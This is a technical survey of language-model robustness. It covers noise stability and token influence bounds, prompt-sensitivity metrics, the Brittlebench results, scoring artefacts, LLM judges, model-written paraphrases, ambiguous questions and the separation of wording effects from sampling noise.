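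$$\delta\|f\|^2=\sum_k(1-\rho^k)W_k\ \ge\ (1-\rho^T)\sum_{k\ge T}W_k.$$

The share of the weight at degree $T$ or higher is thus at most $\delta/(1-\rho^T)$. For a chosen limit $\varepsilon$ larger than $\delta$, it is at most $\varepsilon$ as long as

$$T\ \ge\ \log_{1/\rho}\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon-\delta}.$$

With $\rho=0.9$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the right-hand side is 6.6, so at most 10 per cent of the weight lies at degree 7 or higher. The paper's main text has the fraction upside down, as $1-\delta/\varepsilon$. The logarithm of that expression is negative, so every $T$ would meet the condition. The proof in the appendix has the correct threshold.

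Average sensitivity gives a simpler upper bound, $I[f]/T$, on the weight at degree $T$ or higher. The noise stability bound $\delta/(1-\rho^T)$ approaches this value as $\rho$ approaches 1, so with the best choice of $\rho$ it is never looser. For majority on 101 bits, 13 per cent of the weight lies at degree 15 or higher. The upper bound is 54 per cent from average sensitivity and 35 per cent from noise stability at $\rho=0.9$. With a badly chosen $\rho$, noise stability can give the looser bound. For three-bit majority, a quarter of the weight is at degree 3, and the bounds are 50 per cent from average sensitivity and 53 per cent from noise stability at $\rho=0.9$.

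Haris and colleagues calculated both limits for four language models on texts of 256 tokens. The table gives their figures for the weight at degree 15 and above.

| Model | Limit from average sensitivity | Limit from noise stability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.003 | 0.0005 | 6 |
| BERT | 0.04 | 0.02 | 2 |
| RoBERTa | 0.19 | 0.02 | 9.5 |
| Gemma | 0.043 | 0.0157 | 2.7 |

The paper describes the noise stability figures as more accurate, but both columns are upper bounds, and the true weights are unknown. If both bounds are valid, the lower one is more informative, which gives noise stability an advantage. That advantage is modest for BERT and Gemma, and a search over $\rho$ would be expected to produce it. The paper does not give the value of $\rho$ used for the table.

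The small amount of high-degree weight may also mostly reflect an output that hardly varies, rather than a preference for combining few tokens. If the limit for GPT-2 is its average sensitivity divided by 15, and the figures are shares of the total weight, its average sensitivity is about 0.045 on that scale. By the Poincaré inequality, the variance can't be larger than the average sensitivity, so at least 95 per cent of the weight would be on the constant term.

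### How few tokens matter

Friedgut's theorem gives a limit on the number of inputs that matter, and this limit grows exponentially with average sensitivity. Haris and colleagues argue that the limit is far too loose for real language models.

To show this, the paper measures the geometric influence of each token in GPT-2, RoBERTa and a two-billion-parameter version of Gemma, again on 256 tokens. It does so by taking gradients of the output with respect to the token embeddings. According to the paper, Friedgut's theorem allows up to 1,024 tokens to have at least a tenth of the total influence each, but only 5 to 10 did in the measurements. The first and last tokens consistently had the most influence, though every token had some.

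The comparison with 1,024 is misleading. A text of 256 tokens can't contain 1,024 influential ones, so the theorem's limit rules nothing out at this length. A much tighter limit follows from addition: the influences add up to the total, so no function can have more than ten inputs with at least a tenth of the total each. The count could not have been higher, so it isn't evidence against average sensitivity.

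Influence is still concentrated in a few tokens. Five tokens with at least a tenth of the total influence each hold at least half of it together, whereas five tokens out of 256 would hold 2 per cent if influence were spread evenly. Part of this concentration may be due to position rather than content. GPT-2 predicts the next word from the last token's position, so that token is bound to matter, and Haris and colleagues connect the importance of the first token with "attention sinks", early tokens that attract a large share of a model's attention.

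This evidence comes from changing one token at a time, the approach that Haris and colleagues criticise. Noise stability gives one number for the whole text, so it cannot show which tokens matter or how many. In the table of Boolean functions above, three bits completely decide one function and 101 bits have equal influence over another, yet the two have nearly the same noise stability at $\rho=0.9$. Average sensitivity is also a single total, so only the separate influences can show whether a few tokens matter much more than the rest.

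A gradient describes the effect of a very small change to a word's embedding, smaller than the distance between any two actual words. If a classifier is almost certain of its answer, the gradient may be near zero even though replacing the word would flip the label.

### Training for stability

Haris and colleagues also used noise stability to speed up training. For each training input $X$ they made a noisy copy $Y$, keeping each token with probability $(1+\rho)/2$ and otherwise drawing a random one from the vocabulary. They then rewarded the model for the quantity

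$$\sum_i M(X)_i\,M(Y)_i,$$

where $M(X)_i$ is the probability that the model gives to answer $i$. This is the chance that an answer drawn from the model's output on $X$ matches one drawn from its output on $Y$. It rewards confidence as well as stability. A model that always gives 113 answers equal probability never changes its output, but it scores only 1/113.

The experiments focus on grokking, the late and often sudden improvement on new data. Vasudeva and colleagues also saw it when a small transformer learned addition modulo 113. On that task, the reward cut training from about 4,500 steps to 3,300. The speed-up was similar for learning the parity of two or three bits hidden among 10 to 100, with some wrong training labels. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, a next-token prediction model reached 70 per cent accuracy in 1,000 steps instead of 4,000.

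The paper reports these results as accelerations of about 35 and 75 per cent, but the first figure is an increase in speed and the second is a reduction in steps. Going from 4,500 steps to 3,300 is 36 per cent faster and takes 27 per cent fewer steps, while going from 4,000 to 1,000 is four times as fast and takes 75 per cent fewer.

Each step also takes longer, because the model has to process the noisy copy too. By a common rule of thumb, a forward pass takes a third of the compute of a training step, so one extra pass would cancel nearly all of the saving on the addition task, though not the saving on WikiText-2.

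These models are tiny. The WikiText-2 model had four layers of width 30, a vocabulary of 500 tokens and 1,000 training examples of 20 tokens each. Haris and colleagues searched thoroughly over noise levels and reward strengths to find its best performance. The result is a reason to try the method on larger models, but weak evidence that it would help them. Even the pretrained models in the influence measurements are small by current standards.

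More stability is not always better, either. A model that always gives the same answer with full confidence scores 1, whatever that answer is, so the measure has the same weakness as low sensitivity. On the addition task, if noise affects only the two numbers and 62.5 per cent of tokens stay the same, as in the experiment, a perfect model scores about 0.40, because replacing either number nearly always changes the correct answer.

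Haris and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained on hidden parity without the reward. The transformer's stability started high and fell towards that of the correct function, which is $\rho^k$ for a parity of $k$ bits. The fall began well before the model improved on new data. They suggest choosing, among models with similar error, the one whose stability best matches that of the correct function. This is sensible, but it requires knowing the correct function's stability, which is unknown for most language tasks.

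### Noise on every word of a text

Someone with only black-box access can't take gradients or add Gaussian noise to embeddings, but they can replace words in the text and count how often the label changes. If the model always gives the same label to the same text, the 738-pair guarantee applies to this rate too. Unlike average sensitivity, the rate isn't multiplied by the number of words, so its error doesn't grow with the length of the text.

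The same noise level still replaces more words in a longer text. If each word has a 10 per cent chance of replacement, a 20-word review has two words replaced on average, and 12 per cent of the copies stay unchanged. A 256-word text has about 26 words replaced. A fixed percentage is suited to comparing texts with the same density of errors, while a fixed number of replacements is better for comparing the effect of a few edits.

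Replacing words with random ones from the vocabulary, as in the training experiments, soon produces nonsense. A generator can instead choose all the replacements together so that they fit the text, but then they depend on one another. The formula that splits noise stability by degree assumes independent positions, so the limit on high-degree terms would no longer apply. The share of labels that stay the same would still measure how the model responds to that particular noise.

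Adding noise to every word can reveal combinations of changes that single replacements miss, but only if those combinations occur often enough. In "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", all three adjectives have to change before the review is likely to become unfavourable. If each word has a 10 per cent chance of being replaced, all three change in one copy in a thousand. Raising the chance to 50 per cent makes it one in eight, but half of the other words also change, which may change the correct label. Block sensitivity tests such a group directly, but the group has to be found by search.

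The most useful noise for measuring robustness is the kind that doesn't change the correct answer, such as occasional typing errors throughout a text. Errors that are harmless individually can change a model's answer when they occur together. Suppose a classifier gives the right label when no more than three words contain errors, and changes its answer when there are more. A test that adds one error at a time to a clean text would find no sensitivity. But if each word in a 50-word text had a 10 per cent chance of an error, the classifier would change its answer 75 per cent of the time.

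## Sensitivity to the wording of a prompt

If rewording a question leaves its correct answer unchanged, a perfect model gives the same answer to every version, and its sensitivity to wording is zero. Researchers have reworded many thousands of prompts and usually find a sensitivity above zero. Some of this sensitivity comes from fragile models, but some may come from programs that score answers incorrectly or from rewordings that slightly change the prompt's meaning.

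### Measures of prompt sensitivity

A widely quoted early measure compares accuracies. In 2023 Melanie Sclar and colleagues varied only the formatting of prompts, such as separators, capital letters and spacing. If $A_j$ is a model's accuracy with format $j$, the performance spread is

$$\max_j A_j-\min_j A_j.$$

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis (Sadrieh, 2026), describes a study in which the largest gap was 76 percentage points. This is an extreme case, from models that are now several years old.

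Calculating the spread requires only the model's outputs and the correct answers. The spread never shrinks as one tries more formats, and it misses changes that cancel out. If the model answers only the first 50 of 100 questions correctly with one wording and only the other 50 with another, the spread is zero, even though every answer has changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, add that accuracy cannot distinguish a model that always gives the same wrong answer from one that gives a different wrong answer each time.

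Their own index measures how much the probability of a response changes when another wording replaces the prompt that produced it. For $N$ wordings $x_1,\dots,x_N$ with responses $y_1,\dots,y_N$, where $y_j$ has $L_j$ tokens, it is

$$\psi=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{\big|\ln P(y_j\mid x_i)-\ln P(y_j\mid x_j)\big|}{L_j}.$$

Suppose there are two wordings and each response is a single token. If each response is half as likely under the other wording, both differences in log-probability have size $\ln2$, so $\psi=0.69$. The index can be above zero even when both responses are the same, because the model may give that response a higher probability under one wording. The index can be calculated without knowing the correct answers, but it requires response probabilities, which are unavailable for many commercial models.

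On multiple-choice questions, new templates raised the index most for all eight models that Chatterjee and colleagues tested. For Llama 2 7B, the index was 1.12 for templates (a threefold change in probability per token) and 0.08 for spelling errors (a change of about 9 per cent). On open-ended requests, paraphrases had the largest effect for six of the eight.

Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, propose two measures for classification that work from answers alone. Let $p(y\mid x)$ be the share of wordings under which the model puts input $x$ in class $y$, out of $C$ classes. Sensitivity is the entropy of these shares, divided by its largest possible value:

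$$S(x)=-\frac{1}{\ln C}\sum_y p(y\mid x)\ln p(y\mid x).$$

Suppose a model choosing among six classes answers "person" for 24 of 30 wordings and "entity" for the other six. The entropy of these proportions, 0.8 and 0.2, is 0.50, and dividing by $\ln 6$ gives 0.28. Lu and colleagues used a simpler formula, the share of predictions that differ from the most common one, which gives 0.2 here.

The second measure, consistency, compares two inputs of the same class:

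$$C(x,x')=1-\tfrac12\sum_y\big|p(y\mid x)-p(y\mid x')\big|.$$

If a second question about a person gets the answer "person" under all 30 wordings, its consistency with the first question is 0.8. Low consistency means that rewording affects inputs of the same class differently, so a better prompt may not fix the problem. Unlike sensitivity, consistency can be measured only if the correct class of each input is known.

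Low sensitivity doesn't imply high accuracy. In tests by Errica and colleagues, Llama 3 70B was less sensitive when sorting scientific abstracts by field (0.04) than when sorting questions by type (0.13), but its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was also lower on the abstracts (0.63) than on the questions (0.85). On the entailment task RTE, however, adding one example per class to the prompt cut sensitivity from 0.16 to 0.05 and raised the F1 score from 0.57 to 0.82.

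Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, look for effects of prompt wording that do not show up in the model's answers. They hide every combination of words in a question and record how likely the correct answer is each time. They then split the model's score into contributions from single words, pairs and larger groups, much as a Fourier expansion splits a Boolean function into terms. In their examples, 60 to 80 per cent of the large contributions changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half after a trivial change to the template, even when the answer stayed the same. A user would not notice these changes until one of them flipped an answer, so the changes indicate a possible weakness rather than a failure.

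Across 50 open models, Qin and colleagues found that larger models and fine-tuned models were less sensitive. Chatterjee and colleagues found that neither size nor fine-tuning reliably reduced sensitivity, and one instruction-tuned model had a much higher sensitivity index than its base version. The two studies measure different things, so both results may be right. Both groups found that including worked examples in the prompt reduced sensitivity.

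| Measure | Needed from the model | Needs correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Performance spread | Answers | Yes |
| POSIX | Probabilities of responses | No |
| Entropy over wordings | Answers | No |
| Consistency | Answers | Yes |
| Change in interactions | Probabilities, for many versions with hidden words | Yes |

### How Brittlebench changes a prompt

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the broadest tests so far. The test used six sets of multiple-choice questions (MMLU, ARC, TruthfulQA, MathQA, LogiQA and GPQA), a set of programming tasks and a set of school mathematics problems. It covered Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and six open-weight Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

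The 15 perturbations fall into four groups. Six work at the word level: they add typos, drop stopwords, merge words, split words, put spaces around punctuation or insert runs of spaces. Three pad both ends of the prompt with quotation marks, spaces or line breaks. Three add text, such as a persona or an emotional phrase. The last three are paraphrases by GPT-4o, which change the vocabulary, the syntax or any part of the prompt.

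Some of these changes are severe. By default, the typo test gives each word a 50 per cent chance of receiving a typo, so its result is closer to the effect of noise on every position than to the effect of a single typo.

Romanou and colleagues treat a change as preserving meaning if the correct answer stays the same and the prompt still contains everything needed to find it. They had GPT-5 check the four riskiest perturbations: typos, dropped stopwords, merged words and split words. It judged 100 examples of each perturbation from each multiple-choice benchmark, 2,400 in total, and rejected five. The rejected examples had lost something essential, such as a word relating two quantities.

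Three experts also labelled 35 examples for each combination, and their labels matched GPT-5's in 94 per cent of cases. Since GPT-5 rejected almost nothing, the experts must have rejected most of the disputed examples, unless their sample was unusually difficult. The true failure rate may therefore be several per cent, which would matter because some of the measured effects are only a few points.

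### Splitting the variance between items and wordings

A model's results vary partly because some questions are harder than others and partly because the same question goes right under one wording and wrong under another. Brittlebench separates the two. Let $Y$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $D$ the question and $P$ the wording. The law of total variance gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y\mid D]\big)}_{\text{items}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y\mid D)\big]}_{\text{prompts}}.$$

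Take two questions and four wordings. The model gets the first question right all four times and the second one twice.

| | Share correct | Variance across wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Question 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| All eight answers | 0.75 | 0.1875 in total |

The prompt part is the average of the last column for the two questions, 0.125. The item part is the variance of 1.0 and 0.5, which is 0.0625. The brittleness score is the prompt part divided by the total of the two parts, 0.1875, which gives two thirds. With outputs of $+1$ and $-1$, every variance would be four times as large, and the second question would have a variance of 1. The method of Hahn and colleagues gives the same value to a group of words whose replacements split evenly.

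The brittleness score depends heavily on the model's results on the other questions in the test, so it can differ between two models that are equally unstable. Suppose a model changes its result on one question in ten, getting it right under half the wordings. If it always gets the other nine right, the variance due to wording is 0.025 out of a total of 0.0475, which gives a score of 53 per cent. If it always gets five of the nine right and four wrong, the variance due to wording is still 0.025, but the total is 0.2475, which gives a score of 10 per cent.

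Romanou and colleagues report that wording accounts for roughly half of the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. They ran each prompt only once, so random variation between runs counts as an effect of wording.

MMLU and GPQA had brittleness scores above one half. Romanou and colleagues attribute this to saturation, meaning that models have become about equally good at the content and now differ mainly in their robustness to wording. This may be right for MMLU, but on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, guessing could also produce a high brittleness score. If a model makes a new guess for each wording, no question is consistently easier than any other, and nearly all the variance falls in the prompt part.

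### How much accuracy changed

For each group of perturbations, Romanou and colleagues report the drop for the worst one. The table also gives the average drop for each group, calculated from their figures. All values are in percentage points, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Perturbations | Claude Opus 4.5, worst | Claude Opus 4.5, average | GPT-5, worst | GPT-5, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
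| Word-level | 6.5 | 3.2 | 9.3 | 5.5 |
| Padding | 1.9 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Added text | 1.6 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 0.1 | 5.7 | 5.0 |

Claude Opus 4.5 had a baseline accuracy of 78.6 per cent, and GPT-5 had 74.0. Judging a group of perturbations by its worst variant can overstate the group's average effect. For example, padding a prompt with quotation marks lowered Claude's accuracy by 1.9 points, but spaces and line breaks raised it, so padding did no harm on average. The word-level group also has six perturbations instead of three, so it is more likely to include a bad one.

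GPT-5 lost between 3.5 and 5.7 points under ten of the 15 perturbations, including changes as different as adding a persona and adding a space before a comma. Such similar losses suggest a shared cause, perhaps in how the model returned its answers, though no experiment tests this. The figures are also uncertain because they come from only six benchmarks. The 95 per cent interval for GPT-5's loss from paraphrases is 0.7 to 12.4 points.

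The study's headline figure, a fall of up to 21 per cent, is also in percentage points. Quotation marks around the prompt roughly halved the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, from 43.5 to 21.9 per cent. (An earlier version of the study gave a maximum fall of 12 per cent, which other papers still quote.) With worked examples in the prompt, the same change lowered the accuracy of Qwen 3 8B by 27 points. Pairs of perturbations lowered that model's accuracy on MMLU by up to 45 points, and the order of the perturbations mattered.

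Typos were among the most harmful changes for every model. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), a benchmark of French texts, also found keyboard typos more damaging than the other variations it tested. Larger models lost less accuracy, but their stated probabilities were not consistently more reliable.

A single perturbation changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63 per cent of cases. This count includes any change of order, even a swap of two neighbours, which leaves a rank correlation of 0.94 with the original ranking. When prompts had no worked examples, the average correlation was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation and 0.63 for line breaks at the ends of the prompt.

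The effects on programming are harder to interpret. Word-level changes cut the success rate of Qwen 3 32B from 37 per cent to 1 per cent, because the model copied split words into its code, which then no longer ran. Misspelling a name in code makes it a different name, so these changes hardly preserve meaning. The 99.8 per cent check also did not cover the programming tasks.

### Whether the scoring causes the sensitivity

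In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. If one wording leads a model to answer "B" and another leads it to write out the text of option B, a program that looks only for a letter marks the second answer wrong. This lowers the model's measured accuracy even though it chose the same option both times.

The study tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. For multiple-choice questions, the rigid method compared the probabilities that the model gave to the answer options. For most of the open-ended questions, it used fixed rules to extract an answer from the response. The alternative method used a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was given the question, the correct answer and the response, and had to classify the two answers as matching or not.

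On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B ranged from 25 to 90 per cent under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points across templates. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper gives the range with the judge as 17 points, but 12 values with that range must have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points, so 1.7 is more likely.) Model rankings were also more stable with the judge. The table shows the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, with the same models in both columns.

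| Benchmark | Rigid scoring | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The improvement on GPQA looks larger in the paper's main comparison, from 0.15 to 0.90, because the 0.90 includes three commercial models that the 0.15 leaves out. On MATH, a rule-based program that recognises equivalent expressions did as well as the judge, so automatic scoring is not a problem if its rules are good enough.

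Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, found a related fault in scoring by probability. They trained one model on English text and another on a Spanish translation of it, then gave each model an easy science test in its own language. The English model led by 5.3 points when the researchers compared the probabilities of the options, but both models scored about 33 per cent when they wrote out their answers. The probability of an option depends on how familiar its wording is as well as on whether the model has learned the fact.

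However, individual answers can change even when accuracy is stable. Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73 per cent of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. For the other 27 per cent, some templates led to a right answer and others to a wrong one, and on GPQA this share was 48 per cent. Hua and colleagues see this as evidence that templates have little effect, but someone who asks a single question could reasonably disagree, since the template may determine whether the answer is right.

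Accuracy can stay stable across wordings because changes on different questions cancel out. Suppose a model answers 140 questions in a test of 1,000 correctly under a random half of the wordings each, while its results on the other 860 never change. Its accuracy then has a standard deviation of only 0.6 percentage points across wordings. This is close to the result for Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, where 14 per cent of the questions that people marked had changed. Sadrieh found that 54 per cent of the variability on individual examples came from the interaction between wording and example, and that a single template was rarely best or worst for every example.

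### How far the objection applies to Brittlebench

Brittlebench does not compare the probabilities of options, so that part of the objection does not apply, but its scoring does have a rigid step. The model is instructed to put its chosen letter inside an answer tag, and the scoring program reads only the tag's contents, so a correct answer outside the tag counts as wrong.

The lowest scores suggest that this happened often in the weaker models. Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7 per cent when the prompt included worked examples and was enclosed in quotation marks. Guessing among four options would give 25 per cent, so the model probably failed to give a readable answer to many questions. Part of the 21-point headline drop may have the same cause.

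Claude Opus 4.5 provides a better comparison, because Romanou and colleagues ran a separate analysis of its reasoning that left out questions with unreadable answers. Even with these questions excluded, its accuracy without step-by-step reasoning fell by 2.8 points, from 92.0 per cent on the original prompts to 89.2 per cent after typos, dropped stopwords and extra spaces. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the loss only to 2.4 points. In the main results, the same three perturbations lowered its accuracy by an average of 5.1 points, from 78.6 per cent. The two analyses weight the benchmarks differently, so the difference between them is not purely due to scoring.

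The scoring method therefore probably explains a good part of the largest drops, but not all of the sensitivity. One could measure how much it explains by having people or a judge mark the same outputs again, or by reporting how many answers the scoring program could not read. Whether a missing tag counts as a failure depends on the use. It is a real failure for software that reads only the tag, but it is not evidence that the model can no longer answer correctly.

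### The same requirement in different words

Testing a requirement that a computer can check exactly avoids much of this dispute. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words and counted the words with a program. They used 100 short tasks, three runs per prompt and 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The table gives the results for the nine models in their controlled comparison.

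| Instruction | Answers of the right length |
|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 54.9% |
| "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words." | 48.2% |
| "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N." | 36.7% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 33.8% |

Random variation can't explain gaps of this size. When Zhan and colleagues ran the first wording twice on a slightly larger group of models, the success rates were 49.5 and 49.2 per cent. Negative wording isn't the whole cause. "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" did as well as the plain instruction, and moving the number to the end of a positive sentence lowered the success rate by 18 points.

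The wording also changed how the models ranked. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first with the plain instruction and fifth with "Use no word count except N". Among pairs of models with a clear order, 24 per cent swapped places under that wording.

This is the best evidence that newer models remain sensitive to wording when the scoring is exact, although counting words is a narrow skill. GPT-5.5 had to answer with its reasoning switched off, and a model that can draft and count first might do much better. The scoring is also still somewhat rigid, because the program counts the words in headings, so an eight-word answer under a heading fails.

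### Language models as judges

Using a language model as the judge instead of rigid rules introduces the model's own errors. Janeiro and colleagues list known biases of such judges, which tend to favour longer answers, certain styles, answers in a particular position and their own writing. Most of these biases matter less when a judge only has to decide whether a response matches a known correct answer, as in the experiment by Hua and colleagues, than when it has to choose the better of two essays.

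Leniency is a more serious concern, because a judge that accepts vague or partly wrong answers would give every wording a similar score and make the model look more stable than it is. Human marks agreed closely with the judge's, which makes extreme leniency unlikely. A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave nearly the same accuracies and rank correlations on ARC-Challenge. The main exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash as a test subject. Its standard deviation across templates was 2.0 points when it judged its own answers and 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini judged them, so the choice of judge can change a single model's measured sensitivity by a factor of four.

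Random errors by the judge make a model look more sensitive to wording, the opposite of what leniency does. If a judge got 2 per cent of its verdicts wrong at random, only 78 per cent of the questions that a model answers correctly under all 12 wordings would get 12 matching verdicts, and the rest would look sensitive. The average accuracy would barely change, so a judge can be good enough to compare accuracies but too noisy to identify individual flips.

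A judge's verdicts can also depend on the wording of its own prompt. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested judges with two equivalent sets of instructions on ten questions. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under both sets on eight questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on seven. Ten questions are too few for a precise estimate, and choosing the better response is harder than checking an answer. Even so, anyone who uses a judge to measure sensitivity to wording should keep its instructions fixed during a measurement and also try at least one alternative set.

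### Paraphrases written by a model

Most researchers now have a language model write the paraphrases, because people are slow and expensive. The paraphrases in Brittlebench had little effect on any of the eight models except GPT-5. Llama 3.1 8B gained between 1.8 and 3.2 points when it was given no worked examples. Experts rated about 98 per cent of the paraphrases 4 or 5 out of 5, so poor quality is unlikely to explain this pattern.

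Romanou and colleagues offer two interpretations. Models may be robust to ordinary rewording, or GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by replacing unusual phrases with standard ones or by writing in a style that other models handle well. In the second case, the test would not cover the awkward sentences that real users write. Comparing these paraphrases with human-written ones of the same questions would help distinguish the two explanations.

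Model-written paraphrases can also make questions harder. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, used two 7-billion-parameter models to reword science questions and answer them, and the models were less accurate on the reworded questions. Some of the drop could come from lost meaning, since smaller models may write worse paraphrases. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trains a model to produce paraphrases that expose factual errors. This helps find weaknesses, but the resulting error rate is a poor guide to the effect of typical rewordings, just as the success rate of a chosen attack is a poor guide to the effect of random noise.

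A drop in accuracy after paraphrasing may also suggest that a model had memorised the original questions. But *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that models also often fail on the original wording and succeed on a paraphrase, which memorisation can't explain. Because changes in the two directions partly cancel, the average change in accuracy understates how many answers paraphrasing changes.

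The effect of rewording also depends on the model and the task. In *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026), Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.91 on a task with one prompt and 0.55 with a neutral rewording. That is one of the most extreme results from a very small model. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports no statistically reliable shift in how often four models chose each kind of option across 262 reworded decision questions, such as whether to bring a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. Two judges had to approve each paraphrase. Individual answers may still have changed without shifting the overall rates.

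Results from different studies are also hard to compare because each team writes its own code for typos and other changes. The software tool *perturber* (2026) is meant to fix this by providing 68 standard perturbations. Testing whether these perturbations preserved meaning revealed two faults in the tool's code, which is a reason to check rule-based perturbations as carefully as paraphrases.

### Ambiguous questions

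Zero is the ideal sensitivity only if the question has a single meaning. "When did the team win the championship?" could refer to many teams and years, so two different answers may both be reasonable. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the ideal answer to such a question as a mixture over its possible readings $z$:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z).$$

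By their definition, a perturbation preserves meaning if it leaves the probabilities of the readings, $p(z\mid x)$, nearly unchanged. Such a perturbation can still change the model's answer. Suppose one reading of the original wording is 51 per cent likely and the other 49 per cent, and a paraphrase reverses these figures. The meaning has hardly changed, but a model that answers according to the more likely reading will give a different answer.

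The flip still reveals a problem, because the model picked one reading without mentioning the other. A good response would state the assumption, answer both readings or ask which one the user meant. A model that always picks the same reading has the same fault but zero sensitivity, so low sensitivity on ambiguous questions can hide a failure.

Open-ended requests raise a similar difficulty because they have no correct answer that could be used to check whether two wordings are equivalent. *AlienBench* (2026), which tests the originality of language models' writing, uses five rewordings of a request to invent a creature on another planet. One asks for a description "in detail", and another for a being that "evolved" there. Either addition could reasonably change the response, so a difference in scores would not necessarily show a lack of robustness.

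Paraphrases written by a language model can also make a model look more robust by removing ambiguity from the original question. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, point out that a model has to interpret a question in order to rephrase it, and may write its own interpretation into the paraphrase. If every paraphrase adopts the same interpretation, the answers will agree even though the original question was unclear.

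The method therefore uses fixed rules that make small changes without interpreting the question. The rules swap a word for a common synonym, expand "who's" to "who is", replace "when" with "at what time" or add a short opening such as "Hey so". The method then samples answers to all the versions and measures how much the answers disagree, treating disagreement as a sign of ambiguity.

Disagreement between answers was only a weak sign that a question was ambiguous. Chen and colleagues measured the probability that an ambiguous question gets a higher score than an unambiguous one, which would be 0.5 by guessing. Averaged over two text and two image benchmarks, the rule-based method scored between 0.62 and 0.64 for each of three groups of models, compared with at most 0.59 for methods without perturbations. On one of the text benchmarks, two of the three models scored 0.50 and 0.52. Unstable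 answers alone therefore can't identify the ambiguous questions in a test. People would have to remove those questions first, or accept any answer that is correct under a reasonable reading.

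## Telling sensitivity apart from random variation in the output

A language model usually draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so it can answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose a model gets a question right 80 per cent of the time, whatever the wording. If someone asks it once in each of two wordings, exactly one of the answers will be right in $2\times0.8\times0.2=32$ per cent of cases. Asking twice in the same wording gives the same figure, so none of the disagreement is due to sensitivity to wording. A test that runs each wording only once, as Brittlebench does, can't be used to separate sensitivity from random variation. On a benchmark made up of such questions, with 16 wordings each, the model's brittleness score would be about 94 per cent.

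### Subtracting the noise

The remedy is to run each wording more than once and see how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. Let $p$ be the chance of a right answer with the original wording and $q$ the chance with a paraphrase. One verdict from each wording will differ with probability $p(1-q)+q(1-p)$. Two verdicts from the same wording differ with probability $2p(1-p)$ or $2q(1-q)$, which averages $p(1-p)+q(1-q)$. Subtracting the second from the first leaves

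$$p(1-q)+q(1-p)-p(1-p)-q(1-q)=(p-q)^2.$$

If a model gives a particular yes-or-no verdict with probability $p=0.8$ under one wording and $q=0.6$ under another, verdicts differ in 44 per cent of pairs drawn from different wordings and, on average, 40 per cent of pairs drawn from the same wording, so the rewording accounts for only four percentage points.

For more than two wordings, variances are easier to work with. Suppose the model is right with probability $p_j$ under wording $j$. A single run scores 1 or 0, with variance $p_j(1-p_j)$. The total of $m$ independent runs has $m$ times this variance, and dividing the total by $m$ divides its variance by $m^2$, so the average $\bar Y_j$ has variance $p_j(1-p_j)/m$. The averages for different wordings therefore vary by

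$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar Y_j)=\mathrm{Var}(p_j)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[p_j(1-p_j)]}{m}.$$

The last term is the excess. At $p=0.8$ it is 0.16 with one run per wording, 0.032 with five and 0.008 with twenty.

One can also estimate the excess from the runs and subtract it, with the usual correction of dividing by $m-1$ instead of $m$. With $K$ wordings and $S^2$ as the sample variance of their averages, the corrected estimate is

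$$\hat V=S^2-\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^K\frac{\bar Y_j(1-\bar Y_j)}{m-1}.$$

It requires at least two runs per wording. The table applies it to two questions, each asked five times in four wordings.

| | Right answers out of five, by wording | Variance of the averages | Expected from chance | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 5, 4, 4, 3 | 0.027 | 0.035 | −0.008 |
| Question B | 5, 5, 2, 0 | 0.240 | 0.015 | 0.225 |

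The output for question A varies slightly less across wordings than it would by chance alone, so its estimated sensitivity is negative. An average over many questions should include this negative value as it is, because replacing such values with zero would keep the errors that are too high and discard those that are too low.

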